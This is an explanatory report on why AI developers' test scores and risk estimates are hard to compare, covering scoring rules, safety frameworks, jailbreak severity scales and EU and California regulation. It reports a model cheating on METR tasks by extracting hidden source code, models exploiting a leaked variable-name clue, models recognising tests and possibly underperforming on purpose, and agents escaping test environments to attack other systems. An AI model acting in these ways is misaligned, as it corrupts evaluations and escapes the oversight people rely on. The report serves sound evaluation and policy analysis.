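METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

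| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. The newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. A figure of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of Opus.

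Counting a cheating run as a failure is fair because the model did not do the task as set, but the model may have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it may not be able to do. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

All three rules give the same result for a model that never cheats, so a protocol that prescribes one of them for every model affects only the results of models that cheat. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same scoring rule could still get different results.

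### When a model refuses to answer

Developers train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and many questions on tests of dangerous knowledge resemble those requests. A refusal does not show whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI reports two scores for Astra on four biology tests, one that gives no credit for refusals and one that counts them as successes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, excludes refused questions. The table adds a column of scores that exclude them, calculated from OpenAI's two scores by assuming the two differ only in how they count refusals.

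| Test | Questions | Refusals as failures | Refusals excluded | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The thresholds come from the performance of human experts. How refusals are counted affects only one of the four verdicts. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it otherwise. The difference on that test is 16 questions out of 60.

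OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, which works well for checking a model against a threshold. On ProtocolQA, Astra would fall short of the threshold even if it knew the answer to every question it refused. But upper bounds are no better than lower bounds for ranking models. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to Astra's safety training, not to greater capability.

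Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers every question, so it scores 60 per cent however refusals are counted. Model B refuses 30 questions, 18 of which it could have answered correctly. It scores 42 per cent if refusals count as failures, 60 if they are excluded and 72 if they count as successes, so it can appear less able or more able than A depending on the rule. Excluding refusals gives an accurate score here only because B's refusals are unrelated to difficulty. If B had refused mainly the hardest questions, excluding them would have overstated its ability.

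Testing a version of the model without refusal training removes most of the problem, and OpenAI did this for its more demanding biology tests. But only the developer can supply such a version, and its abilities may differ a little from those of the released model. OpenAI's version did worse than the released model on the SHP2 test but slightly better, at 0.45 against 0.42, on predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter.

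### Questions the model has seen and tests it recognises

A model can score well on an item because its training data contained the answer. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI thinks prior exposure may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the end date of Astra's training data. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, so prior exposure does not explain all of its lead.

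A model with a later training cutoff may have been trained on text about flaws that are new to older models, so a fair comparison needs test items more recent than the latest cutoff among the models compared. Evaluators then have to test the older models on these items too, because scores on the old test can't be compared with scores on the new one.

Clues can also come from the test environment. In a test of protein binding, OpenAI did not tell its models how many of the five candidates in each task were correct. Some interim versions of its models worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". This clue was available to every model but helped only those that noticed it. OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of the clue.

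A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently than in ordinary use. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of evaluation limits what its tests of Astra's behaviour show about other settings. Tests of behaviour are more exposed to this problem than tests of ability, because a model can choose to behave well during a test but can't solve problems beyond its ability, although it could deliberately underperform. Two models that behave identically in ordinary use could therefore get different scores if one recognises tests more often. More realistic tasks would help, but some models may still recognise them as tests more often than others.

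### How much of a gap could be chance?

Even a perfectly fair test uses a limited number of tasks, and another selection of similar tasks would give somewhat different scores. Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A solves 124 (62 per cent) and B solves 112 (56 per cent), a difference of 6 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one selection of tasks to another, would be

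√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 200) = 0.049

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from −3.6 to 15.6 points. The interval includes zero, so on this calculation B could be as good as A.

The results are not independent, however, because both models attempted the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose they both solved 100 tasks, only A solved another 24, and only B solved another 12. The tasks that just one model solved make up 0.18 of the total, and the standard error becomes

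√((0.18 − 0.06²) ÷ 200) = 0.030

The interval now runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points and just excludes zero. Testers can make this calculation only if they have the results for each task, and developers often publish only totals. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that, in public results for AI agents, a small difference in rank is often not enough to call one system better than another.

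Readers also need to know what a published margin of error covers. SecureBio scored one pre-release model at 52.0 ± 0.3 per cent on its 322-question virology test. With that many questions, the choice of questions alone would produce a 95 per cent margin of about 5.5 points. The published margin probably reflects only how much the score varied when SecureBio repeated the same questions.

Neither kind of margin includes the effect of the harness or the scoring rule. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, the sampling margin around Astra's lower score is about 12 points either way. Counting refusals as successes raises that score by 27 points.

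## Can two AI developers' risk estimates be compared if their test scores can?

If testers solved all these problems, they could fairly compare two models' scores on a test of dangerous ability. Each developer would still have to combine its model's score with other numbers to estimate risk, so two models with equal scores can carry very different risks.

### From a score to a risk estimate

The calculation starts with a harm scenario, which describes who causes the harm and how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from Meta, in which an AI system breaks into a company's fully updated network without human help and, for example, holds the company to ransom. The developer then estimates how many people will attempt this in a year.

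Next, it estimates how often those attempts will succeed with the model's help and how often they would have succeeded without it. The test score informs this estimate, but it is not a success rate for real attempts. If an attack has five stages and the model gets each one right 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds only about 1 per cent of the time.

The developer also needs to know what share of attempts its safeguards stop, and how much harm a successful attempt does on average:

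expected successes = attempts × share not blocked × success rate

expected harm = expected successes × average harm per success

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each succeed at 40 per cent of misuse tasks in tests, and real attempts succeed at the same rate. People can use A only through its developer's service, which filters requests. Anyone can download B and run it without filters. A regulator wants comparable figures, so it tells both developers to assume that people make 5,000 attempts a year and that safeguards block 90 per cent of them.

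| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 40% |
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share blocked | 99% | 0% |
| Attempts that get through | 100 | 2,000 |
| Expected successes | 40 | 800 |
| Expected successes on the prescribed assumptions | 200 | 200 |

B leads to 20 times as many successes as A, but the prescribed method gives the same figure for both. That figure is five times the true one for A and a quarter of the true one for B. Both developers followed the instructions and their test scores are accurate, so all of the error is misfit, as it was for the two invented pension funds.

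The regulator could prescribe just one of the two assumptions. If it fixed the number of attempts at 5,000 and let each developer use its own blocking rate, the results would be 20 for A and 2,000 for B, which is the right order but too wide a gap. If it fixed the blocking rate at 90 per cent and let each developer count its own attempts, the results would be 400 for A and 80 for B, which wrongly makes A, the safer model, look riskier. Fixing the blocking rate distorts the comparison more because the share of attempts that gets through differs a hundredfold between the two models, while the number of attempts differs only fivefold. Differences of this size are plausible. In one common test, the cost of finding a reliable way past the safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between leading models, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit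 that ran the test.

Developers' own figures also have problems. A's estimate depends far more on its blocking rate than on its test score. If A succeeded at 41 per cent of tasks instead of 40, expected successes would rise from 40 to 41. If its filters blocked 98 per cent of attempts instead of 99, expected successes would double to 80. A's developer can count the requests its filters stop, but it has to estimate how many they miss, and it has an incentive to estimate low. B's developer cannot observe attempts, because they happen on other people's computers.

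Severity can also change the order. If the average success with A did more than 20 times as much damage as the average success with B, A would be the more harmful model. This could happen if A attracted a few well-organised criminal groups and B attracted mostly amateurs.

### What developers mean by "high" and "critical"

Developers mostly do not publish this calculation. They define levels of capability and decide in advance which safeguards each level requires.

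OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts biological and chemical capabilities in a single category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety document for the product of that name, uses High in biology to mean that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

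That definition doesn't include a number. A critic objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the definition could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices (one in 10,000) or all of them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the company's threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. A model that could talk a beginner through making a known pathogen would reach OpenAI's High level, but not necessarily Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's Critical level seems closer to Anthropic's threshold, but the two may not match, because a model might open a new route to an old weapon. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind assesses biological weapons under one heading with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. When OpenAI revised its framework, it listed nuclear and radiological risks among the areas where it was still developing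 tests.

Ratings of "critical" are particularly hard to compare because OpenAI and Meta define the word differently. OpenAI uses it to describe what a model can do. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Meta's framework reserves it for a model without which the harm scenario would not occur. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models a month apart. Both could be Critical by OpenAI's definition, but the later one might not be critical by Meta's, because the earlier model already makes the scenario possible.

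A risk level can also reflect a developer's caution rather than a finding about the model. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A less cautious developer could have put an identical model one level lower.

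Even if every developer used the same capability levels in the same way, the levels would not measure risk. Models A and B would be at the same level because both succeed at 40 per cent of misuse tasks, but A leads to 40 successes and B to 800. Anthropic uses "low" in its *Risk Report* to describe expected harm, so a model could have both High capability as OpenAI uses the term and low risk as Anthropic does.

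### The study of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that twelve AI developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A safety framework sets out how a company says it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. The study used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores for each criterion ran from 0 per cent, for a practice that the framework did not mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others checked it for consistency.

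Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall and OpenAI 33, while Cohere scored lowest, at 8. The median for the twelve developers was 18. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, but only 39 on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to estimating risk. No developer published probability or severity scores for its risk models. All of them scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

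These omissions make it impossible to compare how cautious the developers are. If two of them both call their remaining risk acceptable, one may be accepting ten times as much as the other. A stated limit would make the claim checkable. Suppose A's developer said it would accept at most 100 expected successes a year. With 10,000 attempts and a success rate of 40 per cent, its safeguards would have to block at least 97.5 per cent of attempts. If a new version of the model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the safeguards would have to block at least 98.75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of danger with a measure of safeguards in this way, and using a risk model to justify the link.

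The overall scores are weaker evidence than the finding about missing probabilities. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so a developer that works carefully but publishes little would score badly, and they gave credit for describing a process without judging whether it was any good. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. There is less room for disagreement about whether a framework contains probabilities, because that is a much simpler question.

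Some developers have since changed their documents. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August give likelihoods in words. In one, "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a model with harmful aims that testing has missed, is "very unlikely". This is closer to a risk estimate than a capability level is, but one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in 20 and another one in 1,000.

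Verbal estimates of likelihood are also hard to combine. Anthropic supports that claim with four arguments. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they may well justify "very unlikely", but only if they are fairly independent. If all four rely on the same test, and the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it, they provide little more evidence than one argument would.

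OpenAI has changed its process too. It was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still applied the existing one in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It doesn't have to include a probability, and two developers can each make a sound case while counting very different amounts of risk as acceptable.

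### Risk compared with what?

Absolute risk is the total risk associated with a model, and marginal risk is how much the model raises risk above some baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, because a tester can see whether people do better at a task with the model than without it, while catastrophes are too rare to provide data on how often they happen.

The risk a model appears to add depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose people succeed at a dangerous task 10 per cent of the time with ordinary tools, 35 per cent with a developer's previous model, and 40 per cent with either its new model or a competitor's. The new model adds 30 percentage points compared with ordinary tools, 5 compared with the previous model and nothing compared with the competitor's. A figure of 5 points from one developer and 30 from another therefore does not show which model is more dangerous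 unless both used the same baseline. Developers have no settled practice for choosing a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, calls the choice an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

Williams and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, criticise using competitors' models as the baseline. In October 2025 they found explicit or implicit references to this practice in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google DeepMind, for example, may relax the security around a model if its capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that once a competitor has released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, strict safeguards on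 their own models do little to reduce the total risk. OpenAI adds that it would announce any relaxation of its safeguards and keep them stronger than the competitor's.

The argument is right if the people one developer turns away use the other model instead. In the earlier example, A's filters stop 9,900 attempts a year. If all of these attempts moved to B and succeeded as often as they would on A without filters, A's developer could remove the filters without increasing the total number of successes. But B faces only 2,000 attempts. If A and B are the only two models, at least 7,900 of the attempts that A blocks are not made on B, and removing A's filters would add at least 3,160 successes a year. Before relaxing its safeguards, a developer therefore needs to know how many blocked users switch to the other model, which is hard to find out.

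For some harms, switching between models hardly matters. For example, a person whose mental health deteriorates while talking to a chatbot was not looking for a model that would cause this. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people who use a risky model, whatever competitors have released. They also point out that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone.

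A developer that wants to use this baseline also has to judge its competitor's model from outside. It may overestimate what the model can do, because the published results come from different tests or exaggerate the model's performance. It may underestimate the competitor's safeguards, because companies keep some of them secret. Either mistake makes relaxing the developer's own safeguards look safer than it is.

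The baseline also changes with every release. If two developers release identical models a month apart, the first may add a great deal of risk and the second almost none, so their results differ even though the models' absolute risks are equal. Small increases can also accumulate unnoticed. If each of 15 successive releases raises total risk by 5 per cent, the total doubles even though no single developer has added much. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could also fall suddenly if one company weakened its safeguards and several others followed at once.

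A baseline fixed at a past date, such as the models available in 2023, would make results easier to compare between developers and over time. But it would increasingly overstate what a new model adds, because attackers already have better tools than they had in 2023. The frozen discount rate in the British pension funds' standard basis has the same weakness.

### A common scale with a moving zero

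In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a draft scale with a moving baseline. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to provide a common method for measuring how severe they are. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the scale's four scores, each from 0 to 3.

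| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

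The scores feed into two categories, severity and likelihood, which combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use still rates low on this scale if it gives attackers nothing they cannot get elsewhere. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful and developers should deal with it through their normal policies.

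The zero point for capability gain moves because existing models and tools keep improving. Suppose a jailbreak in 2026 lets a model find software flaws that no available tool can find, and assessors give it a 2. By 2028 free tools can find the same flaws, so assessors give the same jailbreak on the same model a 0, even though it is no less harmful to a victim than before. The top of the scale may move too, since models without safeguards are becoming more capable.

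Ratings from the same month can share a zero point, so they are useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Ratings from different years do not show whether jailbreaks have become more or less dangerous unless someone rates the old ones again. The draft is open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale, which, according to Tom's Hardware, also uses a moving baseline.

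### Can probabilistic risk assessment give absolute estimates?

For decades, engineers have estimated absolute risk in industries where disasters are rare. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each, and combine the results. For a nuclear power station, for example, they calculate how likely each sequence is to damage the reactor core.

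Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have developed a version for AI. They claim that it combines evidence from different methods into "comparable, quantified absolute risk estimates". The procedure has four main steps:

1. Assessors work through a list of the system's features, such as its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can get access to, and look for hazards connected with each.
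2. They trace the pathways by which a hazard could harm society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They put each risk into a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with the help of reference scales, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the estimates for all the assessed risks into a report card.

This would fill the gap that Stelling and colleagues found, because developers would have to publish a probability and a severity for each risk. It also covers harms that have no test score. Written assumptions would help a reader see why two estimates differ. If A's developer recorded that its safeguards block 99 per cent of attempts, an outsider could question that figure.

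The procedure still requires judgement at every step. Two teams may think of different hazards, follow the pathways to different depths, or weigh the same test result differently. They may also disagree about whether two pathways are independent, which affects the total. These are all application differences in the earlier formula, and a common workbook does not remove them.

AI also lacks much of what makes the method work elsewhere. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each fails, and calculate how often the whole grid will fail. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like this, that there is little historical data on failures, and that a model may develop new ways to fail on its own.

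They therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they limit what a comparison can show. If an assessor decides that a harm has a probability of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year and would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, the expected number of deaths is anywhere from 0.1 to 10 a year. Two models could therefore fall into the same two bands although one is nearly a hundred times as dangerous as the other. In the earlier example, A's 40 successes and B's 800 would fall into neighbouring bands, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, which would rank the models correctly. The prescribed figure of 200 would put both models in the upper band.

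Nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic assessment, which is some evidence that it helps people find weak points in a complex system. It is much weaker evidence that estimates for AI are comparable, because those industries have failure data and parts they can test. To test comparability, several teams would have to assess the same model without consulting one another, as banks do with a hypothetical portfolio. Wisakanto and colleagues list three advances in method and a workbook among their contributions, but no trial of this kind. If the teams' estimates differed by several bands, the results would depend too much on the assessor to be used for ranking developers. Even if the teams agreed, their estimates could all be wrong, because every team might have relied on the same mistaken assumption about how many people will attempt an attack.

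## How do regulators treat AI developers' own risk estimates?

The European Union and California let each developer of advanced AI choose its own method of calculating risk and require it to disclose some of the results. Britain has no such law and relies on developers to cooperate. Governments could instead require every developer to calculate risk in the same way, as bank supervisors do with banks.

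The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable ones, whose harms could spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance.

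The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | The developer, within general quality requirements | The developer | The developer |
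| What must the developer report? | Risk estimates, test results and reasons for release | Summaries of its risk assessments | Nothing |
| Who sees it? | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public for released models; the state's Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Whoever the developer chooses |
| Who checks it? | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission if it decides to | Nobody routinely; the state can sue over false statements | The AI Security Institute, if the developer cooperates |
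| Must anyone compare developers? | No | No | No |

### Risk estimates under the EU Code

A developer that has signed the Code first identifies the risks its model could create. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

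The Code therefore requires the probabilities and severities that Stelling and colleagues could not find in any developer's published framework. But developers may express them in numbers or words, as scores, matrices, probability distributions or "other adequate formats". Suppose three developers each believe that their model has a 2 per cent chance each year of contributing to a cyberattack that does €500 million of damage. One reports the risk as "moderate". Another reports "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The third gives ranges of 1 to 5 per cent and €100 million to €1 billion, so the expected damage could be from €1 million to €50 million a year. All three formats follow examples in the Code, but the AI Office could not tell from the estimates that the developers agree.

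Each developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. Suppose two developers' models can each complete 60 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. One developer puts its tiers at 50 and 80 per cent, and the other at 70 and 90. The first developer must apply the safeguards for its 50 per cent tier, while the second developer's model has not reached a tier. The Code requires both developers to justify their tiers and allow a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of a model's ability, but it does not say how large the margin should be.

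The rules on testing are stricter than those on the final estimate. A developer must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which means going beyond best practice. The Code defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk, so developers' own opinions help set the minimum. Testers must put at least as much skill into elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model could, and must give the model the kind of tools it will have in use. This reduces misfit, because the test suits the model. It also allows application differences, because one developer may assume the misuser is a lone amateur while another assumes a criminal gang.

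To protect models against theft, the Code requires all developers to plan for the same kind of attacker, outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such description of the people who might misuse a model.

### What goes into a Model Report

The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. Only national security laws can justify redactions. The report contains the risk estimates, the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also describes how the developer elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests, and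 includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Test scores are hard to compare when developers apply the tests differently. The AI Office could use this material to trace many of those differences, such as one developer counting refusals as failures and another counting them as successes. The Code does not require the Office to do this. Developers must compare a model's scores with human performance, where applicable, and across model versions and test settings, but they do not have to compare them with a competitor's scores.

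Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones or the model falls under the exemption described below. A developer that finds no qualified evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not require evaluators to use the same tests at every developer.

The public may see much less. A developer publishes a summary of its Model Report only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information.

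### The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code contains one formal procedure for comparing models. A developer can show that a new model is no riskier than an existing one, called the safe reference model, and so avoid some of its obligations. It works through one risk at a time:

1. The developer picks a reference model. This must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result and a Model Report to the AI Office.
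2. It confirms that it knows enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would take, including the parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model.
3. It checks that there are no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.
4. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm that differ materially from those of the reference model. There must be none that it can reasonably foresee.
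5. It compares the two models' scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks. The new model must not score higher on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, although the developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
6. It checks that no known difference in design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards would materially increase the risk, and that nothing else suggests such an increase.

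If a model passes for a risk, its developer does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before release or in later monitoring, and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to provide the six-monthly updates required for its most capable models. The developer still has to explain in the Model Report how the model meets the criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

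The procedure avoids treating equal test scores as equal risk. Models A and B in the earlier example had equal scores, but with A as the reference model, B would fail the sixth step because it has no filters. The procedure also mostly compares a developer's new model with its own older ones, because few companies will share their models' parameters with a competitor. If the old and new models are alike and the developer tests them in the same way, errors from a poor fit between the test and the models will largely cancel out in the comparison.

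The benchmark step depends heavily on how the developer accounts for chance differences in scores. Suppose the new model is as capable as the reference model and the developer runs eight independent benchmarks. On each, the new model has about an even chance of scoring higher through luck alone. Without a margin of error, it would pass all eight about once in 256 attempts. With two benchmarks it would pass about once in four, so a developer that tests more thoroughly would find it harder to qualify.

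A margin of error makes the step easier to pass, so a stronger model can pass too. Suppose the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3 points, and the developer ignores any increase of up to 3 points. A new model that is truly 3 points better on each of two benchmarks would still pass a quarter of the time. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, which makes the step harder to pass. For the developer to be 95 per cent confident that the new model is no better on a single benchmark, the model would have to score about 5 points lower. The Code gives no figure for either margin, so two developers could apply the rule to identical results and reach different conclusions.

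Even a correct comparison shows only that the new model is about as safe as the reference model. A reference model released before July 2025 may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. If it didn't, the comparison covers only the difference in risk between the two models, and the absolute risk remains unknown.

The Code relies on a looser comparison for security. A developer is exempt from the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This usually means comparing models from different companies, but none of the six steps apply. The Code does not say how to treat a model that is better at some tasks and worse at others. A developer that elicits the public model's abilities well and its own model's poorly could claim the exemption even though its own model is more capable.

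### How the Commission has used its powers

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

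So far the EU's AI Office has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

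The Commission has paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the information volunteered by the companies insufficient. In early November the AI Office sent them further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that this was because the Commission still lacked an overall picture, although the companies had reported incidents, and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

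Counting incidents is easier than comparing risk estimates, so if separate company reports did not give the Commission a reliable count, it will probably struggle more to compare estimates that use different formats and scenarios. A common format would not solve every problem, because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, as Virkkunen also said.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

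If the Commission evaluated models itself, it could apply one test to several developers, but it has limited staff for this. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with safety evaluations, including those of AI agents.

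Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened in these tests. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that it generally doesn't cover internal research models and tests before release. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On the official's view, the Act would not cover a developer's internal risk assessment until the assessment had proved wrong.

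### California's SB 53

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It also defines the risk more precisely than the EU Code does. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a bioweapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

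All developers therefore use the same threshold for severity, but not for probability, because "foreseeable and material" does not specify a number. One developer may consider a 1 in 1,000 chance material, while another may ignore anything below 1 in 50.

The definition also sets part of the baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model the law covers. A developer can therefore leave out risk from information in a public library, but it can't leave out risk from information just because a competitor's model also provides it. At least for information, this rules out the baseline that Williams and colleagues criticised.

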